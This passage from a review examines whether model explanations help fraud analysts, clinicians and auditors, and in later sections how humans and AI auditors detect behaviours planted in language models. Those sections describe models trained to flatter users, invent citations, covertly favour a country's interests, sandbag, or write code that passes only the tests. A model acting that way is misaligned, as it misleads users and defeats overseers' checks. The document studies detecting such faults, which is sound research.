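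Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were more accurate, the combination did better than either alone (0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). The paper describes one experiment that used the same design for different tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

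The same team's newer analysis seems to contradict the finding on explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI. The gain from using AI rather than working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002).

But this result comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better models or more suitable tasks. It also compares people who had AI with people who had no help, so it has the same problem as an experiment without the middle group. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. Haag's comparison with advice alone is better evidence of what explanations add, although it covers methods such as feature attribution and counterfactuals, not conversations with a language model.

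Most of this evidence comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies, and the participants in 20 of them were novices. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people recruited on crowdsourcing sites benefited less from AI than other participants. The effect of an explanation on a radiologist could therefore be larger or smaller than these averages.

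## Running the test with professionals at work

The best test of a claim about radiologists is an experiment with radiologists, but the result may still not apply to their normal work if the cases, choices or scoring differ from it. Two studies tested the same kinds of explanation on the same three fraud analysts and reached different conclusions, probably because of such differences.

### The mix of cases

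The analysts check purchases for a large online retailer. A model scores each purchase's risk of fraud from 0 to 1,000. The retailer's system automatically approves most purchases below 500 and rejects those above 617. The analysts review the rest, for which the model's predictions are least certain. They look at details such as the addresses, the buyer's device and the card's history.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first had the analysts judge 200 purchases from these details alone. For the next 200, the analysts also saw the model's score. They then judged 300 purchases with each of three kinds of feature attribution: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees. Each explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it.

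In the abstract, the team reports that all three explanations improved accuracy compared with the score alone. According to the results section, however, the improvement was not statistically significant. The analysts were most accurate when they saw neither the score nor an explanation.

Half of the purchases in this experiment were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those the analysts normally review. This matters because overall accuracy depends on the mix:

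accuracy = p × d + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

Here p is the share of purchases that are fraudulent, d is the share of frauds the analysts detect, and f is the share of legitimate purchases they wrongly reject. The last column of the table shows what accuracy would be with 15% fraud, assuming that d and f stay the same.

| What the analysts saw | Frauds detected | Legitimate purchases rejected | Accuracy with 50% fraud | Accuracy with 15% fraud |
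|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 35.9% | 15.7% | 62.0% | 77.0% |
| Details and score | 25.0% | 19.6% | 51.0% | 72.1% |
| Details, score and LIME | 27.0% | 10.1% | 58.6% | 80.5% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 25.6% | 12.7% | 56.5% | 78.1% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 31.1% | 12.0% | 59.7% | 79.5% |

The analysts did best without the model on the artificial mix of purchases, but they would have done best with explanations on the real mix, because with them they rejected fewer legitimate purchases, and most purchases are legitimate. Many of the differences could be due to chance, so these results don't prove that the explanations helped. But the ranking changes even though the analysts' behavior is the same in both columns, and a company that relied on the first ranking could have chosen the wrong tool.

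### A more realistic test

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, tested the analysts again on purchases they had not seen. This time 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, and each condition had 500 purchases.

In the first study, the analysts had to approve or reject every purchase. At work, they can also escalate a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer, and the second study allowed this. The researchers assumed that the senior colleague would always be right and take ten minutes.

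They also added two kinds of placebo explanation. One listed random features from the model's data, and the other listed details that have nothing to do with fraud, such as whether the price contained a 4 or the last two digits of the buyer's IP address. In all conditions, the analysts answered the same questions about their confidence and the quality of the information. In the first study, analysts had given ratings only when there was an explanation, so those ratings had no baseline.

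Both studies used a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees and is much simpler than a deep network, so the results don't show how well explanations of deep networks work. The lessons about designing experiments still apply, because the mix of cases, the options users have and the consequences of each error affect an experiment in the same way whatever the model is.

### Counting the money lost

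The second study's main measure was *percent dollar regret*, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what the retailer would have earned if every decision had been right.

A legitimate purchase of value v is worth 4v to the retailer, which receives v now and an expected 3v from the customer's later purchases. When an analyst wrongly rejects the purchase, the researchers assume a 50% chance that the sale is lost and a 10% chance that the customer never returns, so the expected loss is 0.5v + 0.1 × 3v = 0.8v. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs 3v, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a fee and may attract more fraud.

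percent dollar regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate purchases rejected + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate purchases)

Suppose two analysts each review 100 purchases of $100, of which 15 are fraudulent. The possible revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000.

| | Legitimate purchases rejected | Frauds approved | Accuracy | Money lost | Percent dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
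| Analyst A | 10 | 8 | 82% | $800 + $2,400 = $3,200 | 9.4% |
| Analyst B | 4 | 10 | 86% | $320 + $3,000 = $3,320 | 9.8% |

Analyst B is more accurate but loses the retailer more money.

The paper gives the fraud parameter as −3, which is its effect on revenue, so it has to enter a formula for losses as +3. Otherwise, the formula would count approved frauds as gains. If all purchases have the same value, using +3 and the analysts' error rates with the score alone gives a loss of 9.1%, close to the reported 8.9%.

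The team chose these parameters after the experiment, from sales records and conversations with the analysts. Because they could have picked values that favored one result, they repeated the analysis with many other combinations. For example, they varied the cost of approving a fraud from one to six times the price. No combination produced a significant difference between conditions.

### What the analysts did with explanations

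| What the analysts saw | Percent dollar regret | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Frauds detected | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
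| Details, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score made the analysts significantly faster and more accurate. But it hardly changed the amount of money lost, because they rejected fewer legitimate purchases but missed about as many frauds.

Adding explanations did not significantly improve any measure. Decisions took 58 to 67 seconds with explanations, compared with 51 with the score alone, and the slowdown was significant for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. Placebo explanations produced much the same results as real ones.

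The times include ten minutes for each escalation. Without those minutes, the averages are about 38 seconds with the score alone, 42 to 49 with the real explanations, 49 with random features and 53 with irrelevant ones. The analysts apparently spent extra time on any explanation they were shown. In interviews afterwards, one described reading the explanations carefully and double-checking them, while another had stopped using those that made no sense. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that analysts would skip some of this checking on a normal working day. If so, the experiment overstates the delay that explanations cause.

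Explanations made the analysts more confident. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. But they escalated about as many purchases as before, and the largest loss occurred with LIME, which raised their confidence most. They also recognized that the placebos were poor, rating the information in those conditions as worse than the purchase details alone, even though the screen still showed those details. As in the surveys described earlier, the analysts' opinions did not indicate how well they were deciding.

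The study found no significant benefit, but its results are too imprecise to exclude a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. At a 15% fraud rate, 500 purchases contain only about 75 frauds, so even the drop in detection from 49% to about 39% could be due to chance. Percent dollar regret is also imprecise because a few expensive mistakes can dominate it. If all purchases had the same value, the error rates with LIME would give a loss of 9.7% instead of 11.6%.

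Another weakness is the order of the conditions. All three analysts started with the purchase details alone, then received the score, then SHAP and the other explanations, with the placebos toward the end. Practice may account for some of the improvement that the researchers attribute to the score. But practice can't fully explain the rise in confidence, because confidence fell again with the placebos.

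Finally, only three analysts took part. They were all who were available for this work, so the results are informative about this team, but another team might use explanations differently.

In the interviews, the analysts asked for things that might have helped more: explanations they could easily check against the rest of the data, and a record of how accurate similar explanations had been. One wanted all the important information in a single window, to avoid scrolling.

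### Can explanations expose a biased model?

In medicine, regulators have called for explanations partly as a safeguard. They hope that a clinician who sees a model's bad reason will ignore the model.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, saw their chest X-rays and test results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI and six others with a model's predictions. A randomly chosen half of the participants also saw heat maps with those predictions.

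The model was deliberately biased for three of those six patients. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a version that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps showed that the biased model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the AI changed this.

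| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which was not statistically significant. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left over a third of the harm uncorrected.

These clinicians had warnings comparable to the heat map of a metal token described at the start, yet their accuracy barely recovered. But they were not radiologists, and each saw only three biased predictions, too few to learn from experience that the model was unreliable.

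### Boxes, examples and step-by-step reasoning

The type of explanation can change how readily doctors follow advice. In 2022, a simulated AI system advised 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most of them still in training, on eight chest X-rays each. Its advice was right for six and wrong for two. Half of the explanations drew a box around the important part of the X-ray, and the other half showed a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. Radiologists made both types.

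| | Accuracy when the advice was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Seconds spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 92.8% | 23.6% | 19 |
| Typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% | 23 |

The boxes led to significantly better diagnoses when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the difference was not significant, but each person saw only two such cases, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. Physicians followed the advice faster with boxes, whether or not it was right. They did not rate the boxes as significantly more useful or feel more confident with them.

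Across all cases, physicians were right 76% of the time with boxes and 71% with examples. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice. All the advice came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none. It also can't show how many errors the wrong advice caused, because nobody gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice.

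*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable recent result. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and CT or MRI images. Three groups received advice from GPT-4, now an old model. One group got a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another got five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third got step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis.

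| Group | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – |
| Diagnosis only | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five diagnoses | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw only a diagnosis (p = 0.040). But asking GPT-4 to reason also made its diagnoses 5 points more accurate, so the two groups received different advice as well as different explanations. The advantage of reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it was no longer significant when they looked only at patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong.

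Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians recognize the model's mistakes, but their data support this only in comparison with a list of five possible diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice 30% of the time when they saw reasoning, 63% to 80% of the time when they saw the list, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw only a diagnosis. Compared with a diagnosis alone, reasoning seems mainly to have made them more willing to accept *correct* advice. That helps, but GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any of the groups.

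To separate the two effects, a researcher could have the model produce its reasoning and diagnosis once, then show both to one group and only the diagnosis to another. Both groups would then receive the same diagnosis.

### What studies of professionals usually measure

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies that tested explanations of working AI models, mostly on people with medical training. Fifty of these studies were about supporting decisions. Yet the review lists only 23 that measured how well people did their task and two that measured reliance, compared with 29 that measured trust and 27 that measured whether people found the explanation useful.

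The studies had 34.5 participants on average, but many were much smaller. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those acknowledged the sample size as a limitation.

Studies that do measure performance may still leave out the comparison with advice alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which five anesthesiologists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen, using a model with SHAP explanations. The experiment compared these predictions with the doctors' unaided ones, but never tested the doctors with the model's score alone.

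In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants received a model's advice along with facts about its performance, the contributions of different features, or similar examples. All three groups detected 60% to 62% of infections on average, compared with 10% when participants used a standard clinical rule. Judging by these figures, telling people how well the model performs worked about as well as explaining its output.

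The pattern is similar outside medicine. For *Evaluating explainability of time series models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues visited two industrial sites and tested explanations on 14 control room operators. The models were transformers, the kind of deep network used in language models, applied to measurements that change over time. The operators compared explanations, predicted the model's output and rated their satisfaction.

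To find out whether explanations help operators run the plant better, a researcher could replay recordings of past faults and false alarms, with and without explanations. The researcher would measure how often operators intervene correctly and how long they take. A replay puts no equipment at risk, just as a hospital can test explanations on old X-rays without endangering patients.

### Planning a study with few experts

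A hospital that wants to test the pneumonia heat map on radiologists must first decide whose performance it wants to learn about. If only six radiologists will ever use the map and all six take part, the hospital can make the result more precise by having them read more X-rays.

The test needs more radiologists if its conclusions are to apply to radiologists elsewhere, because the map may help some and hinder others. Suppose the map's true effect varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Even if three radiologists read an unlimited number of X-rays, the 95% margin of error for the average effect would be about 15 points. With 12 radiologists, it would be about 4.

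The hospital can then work out how many X-rays it needs. The use statement requires at least 5 fewer wrong reports per 100 flagged patients without pneumonia. If the map reduces wrong reports from 30 to 25 per 100, the study needs about 1,250 readings of these patients' X-rays in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Since about half of the network's flags are false alarms, that means 2,500 flagged X-rays per condition. At two minutes per X-ray, six radiologists would each spend about 28 hours reading for the two conditions combined. Having them read the same X-rays with and without the map, several weeks apart, would reduce the number of X-rays needed.

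A small study cannot confirm that the map stays within the limit on missed cases. If radiologists normally miss 5 of every 100 flagged patients who have pneumonia, confirming that the map adds no more than 1 missed case per 100 would take nearly 6,000 such patients in each condition. A small study can only check for a much larger increase, so the hospital would have to keep counting missed cases after introducing the map.

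Experts have little time for a test, and each extra condition leaves fewer decisions for the others. The fraud analysts made 3,500 decisions across seven conditions, or 500 per condition. The hospital would do better to choose one heat map in advance, perhaps by watching two or three radiologists use several, and compare it with what radiologists already have.

A full placebo condition can wait until the map seems to help and the hospital wants to know whether the map's content is the reason. The hospital can run a smaller check earlier. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the features and contributions in the explanations for 10 patients without telling the clinicians. Ten cases can show that a clinician accepts nonsensical explanations, but they are too few to estimate how often this happens.

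When the condition of interest is rare, the natural mix of cases may contain too few positive cases to measure how many of them participants miss. Adding more improves the measurement, and the researcher can recalculate accuracy for the natural mix, as in the table of fraud results. But participants may become more suspicious when they notice how many positive cases there are. The hospital can use the pneumonia network's flagged X-rays in the order they arrived, because about half of the flags are correct.

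To balance the effect of practice, half of the radiologists can start with the heat map and half without it, and then switch. But those who start with the map may learn something about the network that still helps them after the switch, which would make the map look less useful. Comparing the two groups' results from before the switch gives a rough check.

The radiologists should also have time to learn from feedback. The fraud analysts pointed out that at work they regularly hear which of their decisions were wrong, but the experiment gave them no feedback. The hospital could begin each condition with 50 practice X-rays, reveal the true diagnosis after each one, and count only the decisions made after the practice. It should ask radiologists to work at their usual pace and let them request a second opinion if they normally can. Before anyone sees the results, it should decide how much to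 penalize each kind of error and the time a second opinion adds.

Finally, the hospital should look at each radiologist's results separately. An average gain of 3 points among six people could mean that everyone improved a little, or that one improved by 18 points and the other five did not improve. In the second case, the hospital should ask that radiologist how they used the map before buying it for everyone.

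## Using explanations to audit a model

Developers and auditors use explanations to find out what is wrong with a network as a whole, whereas a radiologist uses one to judge a single X-ray. To test whether an explanation helps auditors, a researcher can give them a model with a known fault, show the explanation to half of them, and measure its uplift, which is the difference in how many in each half find the fault.

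The researcher also needs a sound model, because an auditor who reports a fault in every model never misses one. Suppose one copy of the pneumonia network outputs "pneumonia" whenever an X-ray carries a certain hospital's tag, and another copy ignores the tag. Forty auditors examine each copy without heat maps, and another forty examine each copy with them. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Report the fault in the faulty copy | Report it in the sound copy |
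|---|---|---|
| Without heat maps | 12 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| With heat maps | 24 of 40 | 16 of 40 |

The heat maps help 12 more auditors in 40 find the fault, an increase of 30 percentage points, but they also cause 12 more false alarms. The maps have made auditors more suspicious but no better at telling the two copies apart.

### Designing the test

Most researchers plant the fault themselves so that they know the right answer, but they still have to check that the model has learned the fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate children's stage of development from X-rays of their hands. They pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. They then added the tag to images that the network had put in other categories and counted how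 often the output changed to "pre-puberty". They classed a network as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10% of the time.

Natural faults are more realistic, but the researcher first has to find them and work out what causes them. Auditors may also report a real fault that the researcher didn't know about, and a simple scoring rule would count that report as a mistake.

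A person can audit a given model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI auditor can start again with no memory of the last attempt, so a researcher can try many tools on the same model.

Finally, the researcher has to define what counts as finding the fault. The easiest standard is to have auditors say whether the model is fit for use, but they can reject a faulty model for the wrong reason. A stricter standard is to have them describe the fault. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, did this with models that predict how patients will fare after a stroke. In some models, they planted an error that made the predicted risk too low for one group of patients. The auditor had to describe the group, and the description counted as correct if its overlap with the true group was at least 0.5:

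overlap = patients in both groups / patients in at least one of the groups

Suppose the model underestimates the risk for 1,000 patients aged 75 or over with an irregular heartbeat. An auditor who reports the 1,300 patients aged 70 or over with an irregular heartbeat has found the fault, because the overlap is 1,000/1,300, or 0.77. Reporting all 4,000 patients aged 75 or over would not count as finding it, because the overlap would be only 1,000/4,000, or 0.25.

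Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose going further by having the auditor repair the model and scoring how well the repaired model performs. Their planned benchmark has two controls that would suit any audit test. One auditor gets no explanation, and another gets a plain description of the fault. If even the auditor with the description can't repair the model, the task is too hard to reveal differences between explanations.

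### Can people find the fault?

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells programs for recognizing animals. The testers saw photos of dogs, a network's answers and one of three kinds of heat map. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

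Median ratings with the three kinds of heat map were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network, and 1, 2 and 1 for a network trained on partly wrong labels. Testers also rejected a network whose last layer the researchers had reset to random values, and one that had to classify breeds it had never learned. In all these cases, they relied mainly on the network's wrong answers rather than the heat maps. Someone who knows dogs can tell a beagle from a poodle without an explanation, but testers might depend more on explanations in a field they know nothing about.

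Heat maps should have been most useful for a network that had learned to recognize backgrounds instead of dogs. Most testers noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, but this did not reliably lead them to reject the network. The median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, but some testers still recommended the network.

A 2022 simulation also suggests that the network's answers were more informative than the heat maps. Chen and colleagues trained AI agents to detect the fault caused by wrong labels. Agents given the network's answers were right more than 95% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for agents given heat maps instead.

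The 2020 experiment had two gaps. All the testers saw heat maps, so it couldn't measure uplift, and it didn't examine whether knowing what to look for makes a difference. Adebayo and colleagues filled both gaps in 2022 with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told some of them that the network might rely on an irrelevant cue. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or none:

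- SmoothGrad heat maps.
- TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user names, such as "hospital tag".
- The training images that had influenced the output most.

The table shows the median ratings, again from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Not told, sound network | Not told, faulty network | Told, sound network | Told, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
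| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no explanation enabled participants who didn't know about the cue to reject the faulty network, and that only TCAV enabled those who did know. This is slightly harsher than the results in the table warrant. Among participants who were not told about the cue, those with heat maps or TCAV rated the faulty network a point lower than the sound one, while those without explanations rated the two equally. The explanations may have raised some doubts, but the faulty network's rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a tester who is unsure won't stop a release. The training images lowered ratings of both networks equally.

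TCAV's better result depends on users thinking of the right concept to test. An auditor who hasn't considered that a network might rely on hospital tags will test medical concepts and find nothing unusual.

Heat maps can also cause false alarms. In the hand X-ray experiments, the researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0. Maps from networks that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. Maps from networks that *ignored* the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag, or the metal token in the hospital images described at the start, is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the network relies on that feature. The auditor can erase the token and run the network again to see whether the output changes.

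*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more favorable view and argues that some explanations may reveal cues that nobody suspected. It proposes a score for how well different explanations expose such cues. A good score would show that an explanation contains the information, but people might still miss it, as the quality testers did.

People have done much better in at least one experiment. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Olson and colleagues, in which non-experts examined a program that had learned to play Space Invaders. The researchers had hidden the position of its ship from the program. Counterfactual explanations raised the share of people who identified this flaw from 57% to 90%. The flaw was probably easier to recognize, because anyone who knows the game expects the ship's position to matter.

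### More recent audits by people

Newer human audits of language models have had mixed results. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams discovered a model's planted objective. But in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four people correctly classified only one of five models as faulty or sound, wrongly flagging all three sound ones. With more time and tools, the team classified two of the five correctly. These exercises have too few teams and models to estimate how much any one tool helps.

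Studies of image classifiers have begun to include more of the necessary comparisons. *DEXTER* (2025) had 100 crowd workers judge written reports on classifiers trained with and without gender bias, a design that can measure false alarms as well as detections. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) had graduate students mark which of a model's concepts were irrelevant to its task, so that the researchers could remove them. The study ran only six sessions, too few to estimate how often other auditors would succeed.

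Some studies still rely on participants' opinions. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues, 2026) presents a headset display that projects heat maps onto the objects around the user. Participants with a background in AI clearly preferred it to conventional tools and found it more engaging, but also more mentally demanding. Like the ratings discussed earlier, these opinions don't show whether the display would help participants find more faults in a model.

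### An AI auditor and 56 language models

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor to compare many tools on the same models. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. These behaviors include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit, it listed ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them described the planted behavior. The researchers ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool, for a total of 11,648 audits across 13 conditions, which is more than any team of people could do.

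| What the auditor could use | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty steering" | 22.3% |

In text completion, the auditor gives the model the beginning of a text to continue instead of a message to answer. This tool worked best, but only when a second language model wrote many varied beginnings. When the auditor wrote them itself, it did no better than with chat alone. Honesty steering, which changes the model's internal activity to try to make its answers more honest, had the worst result.

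Five of the tools read or changed the models' internals, and whether they helped depended on how a model had learned its behavior. The benchmark has four groups of 14 models, and each group was trained differently. On average, these tools raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group, made almost no difference in another, and lowered it by about 4 percentage points in the other two. Testing only one group would therefore not have shown how well the tools worked on the others.

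Internal tools were sometimes very useful. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditor discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which lists the concepts active inside the model. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. But two tools that used only inputs and outputs did better, with 15.

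The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, because an auditor can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed, and every model has a planted behavior. A tool that scores well could therefore still waste a lot of a developer's time.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Some tools produced output that pointed to the planted behavior, yet the auditor did no better with them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes.

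One problem was that the auditor used the tool too little or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the auditor never tried it. The helper model fixed this by doing the work automatically.

Distraction is another problem. Honesty steering often made models produce false admissions of faults, which the auditor then investigated. When the auditor read the summaries of test conversations, it questioned the model only about a third as often as with chat alone, and missed behaviors that it would normally have found.

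The third cause is that the auditor had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the right answers only for the tests. The sparse autoencoder listed concepts related to programming contests and their input formats, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating.

Similarly, many of the quality testers in the 2020 experiment saw the odd highlighting and still didn't reject the network. A researcher who tests an explanation should record whether auditors opened it, what they noticed in it and what they concluded. Better training might help if nobody opened the explanation, but the explanation itself needs to change if everyone noticed the evidence and misread it.

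### Faults that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?*, by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, tests tools on faults that arose by themselves. An automated procedure collects these in four steps:

1. It gives a language model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and records 30 responses to each.
2. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behavior in the responses.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior occurs after each edit.
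4. A separate AI judge assesses how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked the language model Gemma-3-27B to explain a computer program. One function in the program had two parameters, "max" and "min". It multiplied a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounded down and added "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, the result can be anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9.

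The model gave a wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, and the misleading parameter names were evidently the cause. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which didn't change what the program did, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. For example, renaming the parameters lowered the error rate from 87% to 3%, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims were also plausible, because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying.

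The researchers made no claims from edits with effects between 15 and 50 points. This makes wrong labels less likely, because with 30 responses to each version of a prompt, chance alone can shift the measured difference by up to about 25 points. They also removed edits that changed several things at once and behaviors that varied for no apparent reason.

Next, another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. This is a form of counterfactual simulation in which the predictor is an AI system. In some conditions, Claude Opus 4.8 could also use one of three tools, up to five times per claim, to read the audited model's internal activity. Two were the activation oracle and sparse autoencoder used in AuditBench. The third, a natural-language autoencoder, describes internal activity in ordinary sentences.

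None of the tools improved the predictions. This was true for both main models under investigation, for predictors from three companies, and for a model that reasons before answering. The tools still did not help after the researchers had an AI system spend a night optimizing the instructions and settings for each one.

The tools affected the predictor's answers but misled it about as much as they helped, probably because their outputs rarely stated a cause. The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the resulting behavior, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. For the random-number function, a list containing "maximum", "minimum" and "range of values" would not show the predictor whether the names had caused the mistake.

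The predictor was not allowed to edit the prompt or change the model's internals, because it could then have run the experiment instead of predicting the result. Real auditors who can query a model don't have this restriction and could simply rename the parameters. Karvonen and colleagues accept that this makes their test artificial, but argue that internal tools matter most where no such experiment is possible, for example in finding out whether a model behaved well only because it had recognized a test. If a tool fails when researchers can check its answers, they have little reason to trust it on questions like that one.

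Defenders of these tools often say they are meant to suggest causes, which the auditor then tests in other ways. The researchers looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested a cause. In each one, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. Four cases are not many, though, and AuditBench contains better examples, such as the model that was skeptical of regulation.

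### Why planted and natural faults give different verdicts

Karvonen and colleagues think internal tools do better on planted faults because planted faults put something out of place inside the model. If a model has learned to bring up submarines, a tool may report "submarine" during a conversation about something else, and the auditor will notice. The cause of a natural fault is usually part of the prompt, so nothing the tool reports about the random-number function seems out of place.

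How easily a tool finds a planted behavior also depends on how the model learned it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small language models the same harmless behaviors, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that each behavior occurred about equally often under every method. An activation oracle still succeeded far more often on models trained with some methods than with others. Its average success rate was 41.1% on these models and 16.3% on a further set that had learned the behaviors another way. No training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to audit.

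This makes it risky to rank tools by their results on one set of planted faults. The tools also generally worked best when they could compare the model with a version from before the training, which an auditor of a finished product may not have.

The tasks also differed, so it is hard to say how much of the contrast is due to the faults. In AuditBench, the auditor had to discover an unknown behavior. In the study of natural faults, the predictor already knew the behavior and a possible cause, and only had to judge whether that cause was real. A list of active concepts might well be more useful for discovering a behavior than for judging a proposed cause. The predictor was also a much stronger language model than the auditor in AuditBench, so a tool may have helped it less. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving the same auditor the same task on both planted and natural faults.

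Tools that read a model's internals don't always have an advantage, even when the faults are planted. *Pando* (2026) trained 720 language models to follow known decision rules. When the models explained their own decisions faithfully, questioning them worked at least as well as any of these tools.

A tool that works on planted faults is therefore worth trying on natural ones, but its success is not yet evidence that it will work on those too. A researcher testing a tool on the pneumonia network could use several planted faults and the natural one that Zech and colleagues found, the network's reliance on which hospital an image came from.

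### Do results with AI auditors apply to people?

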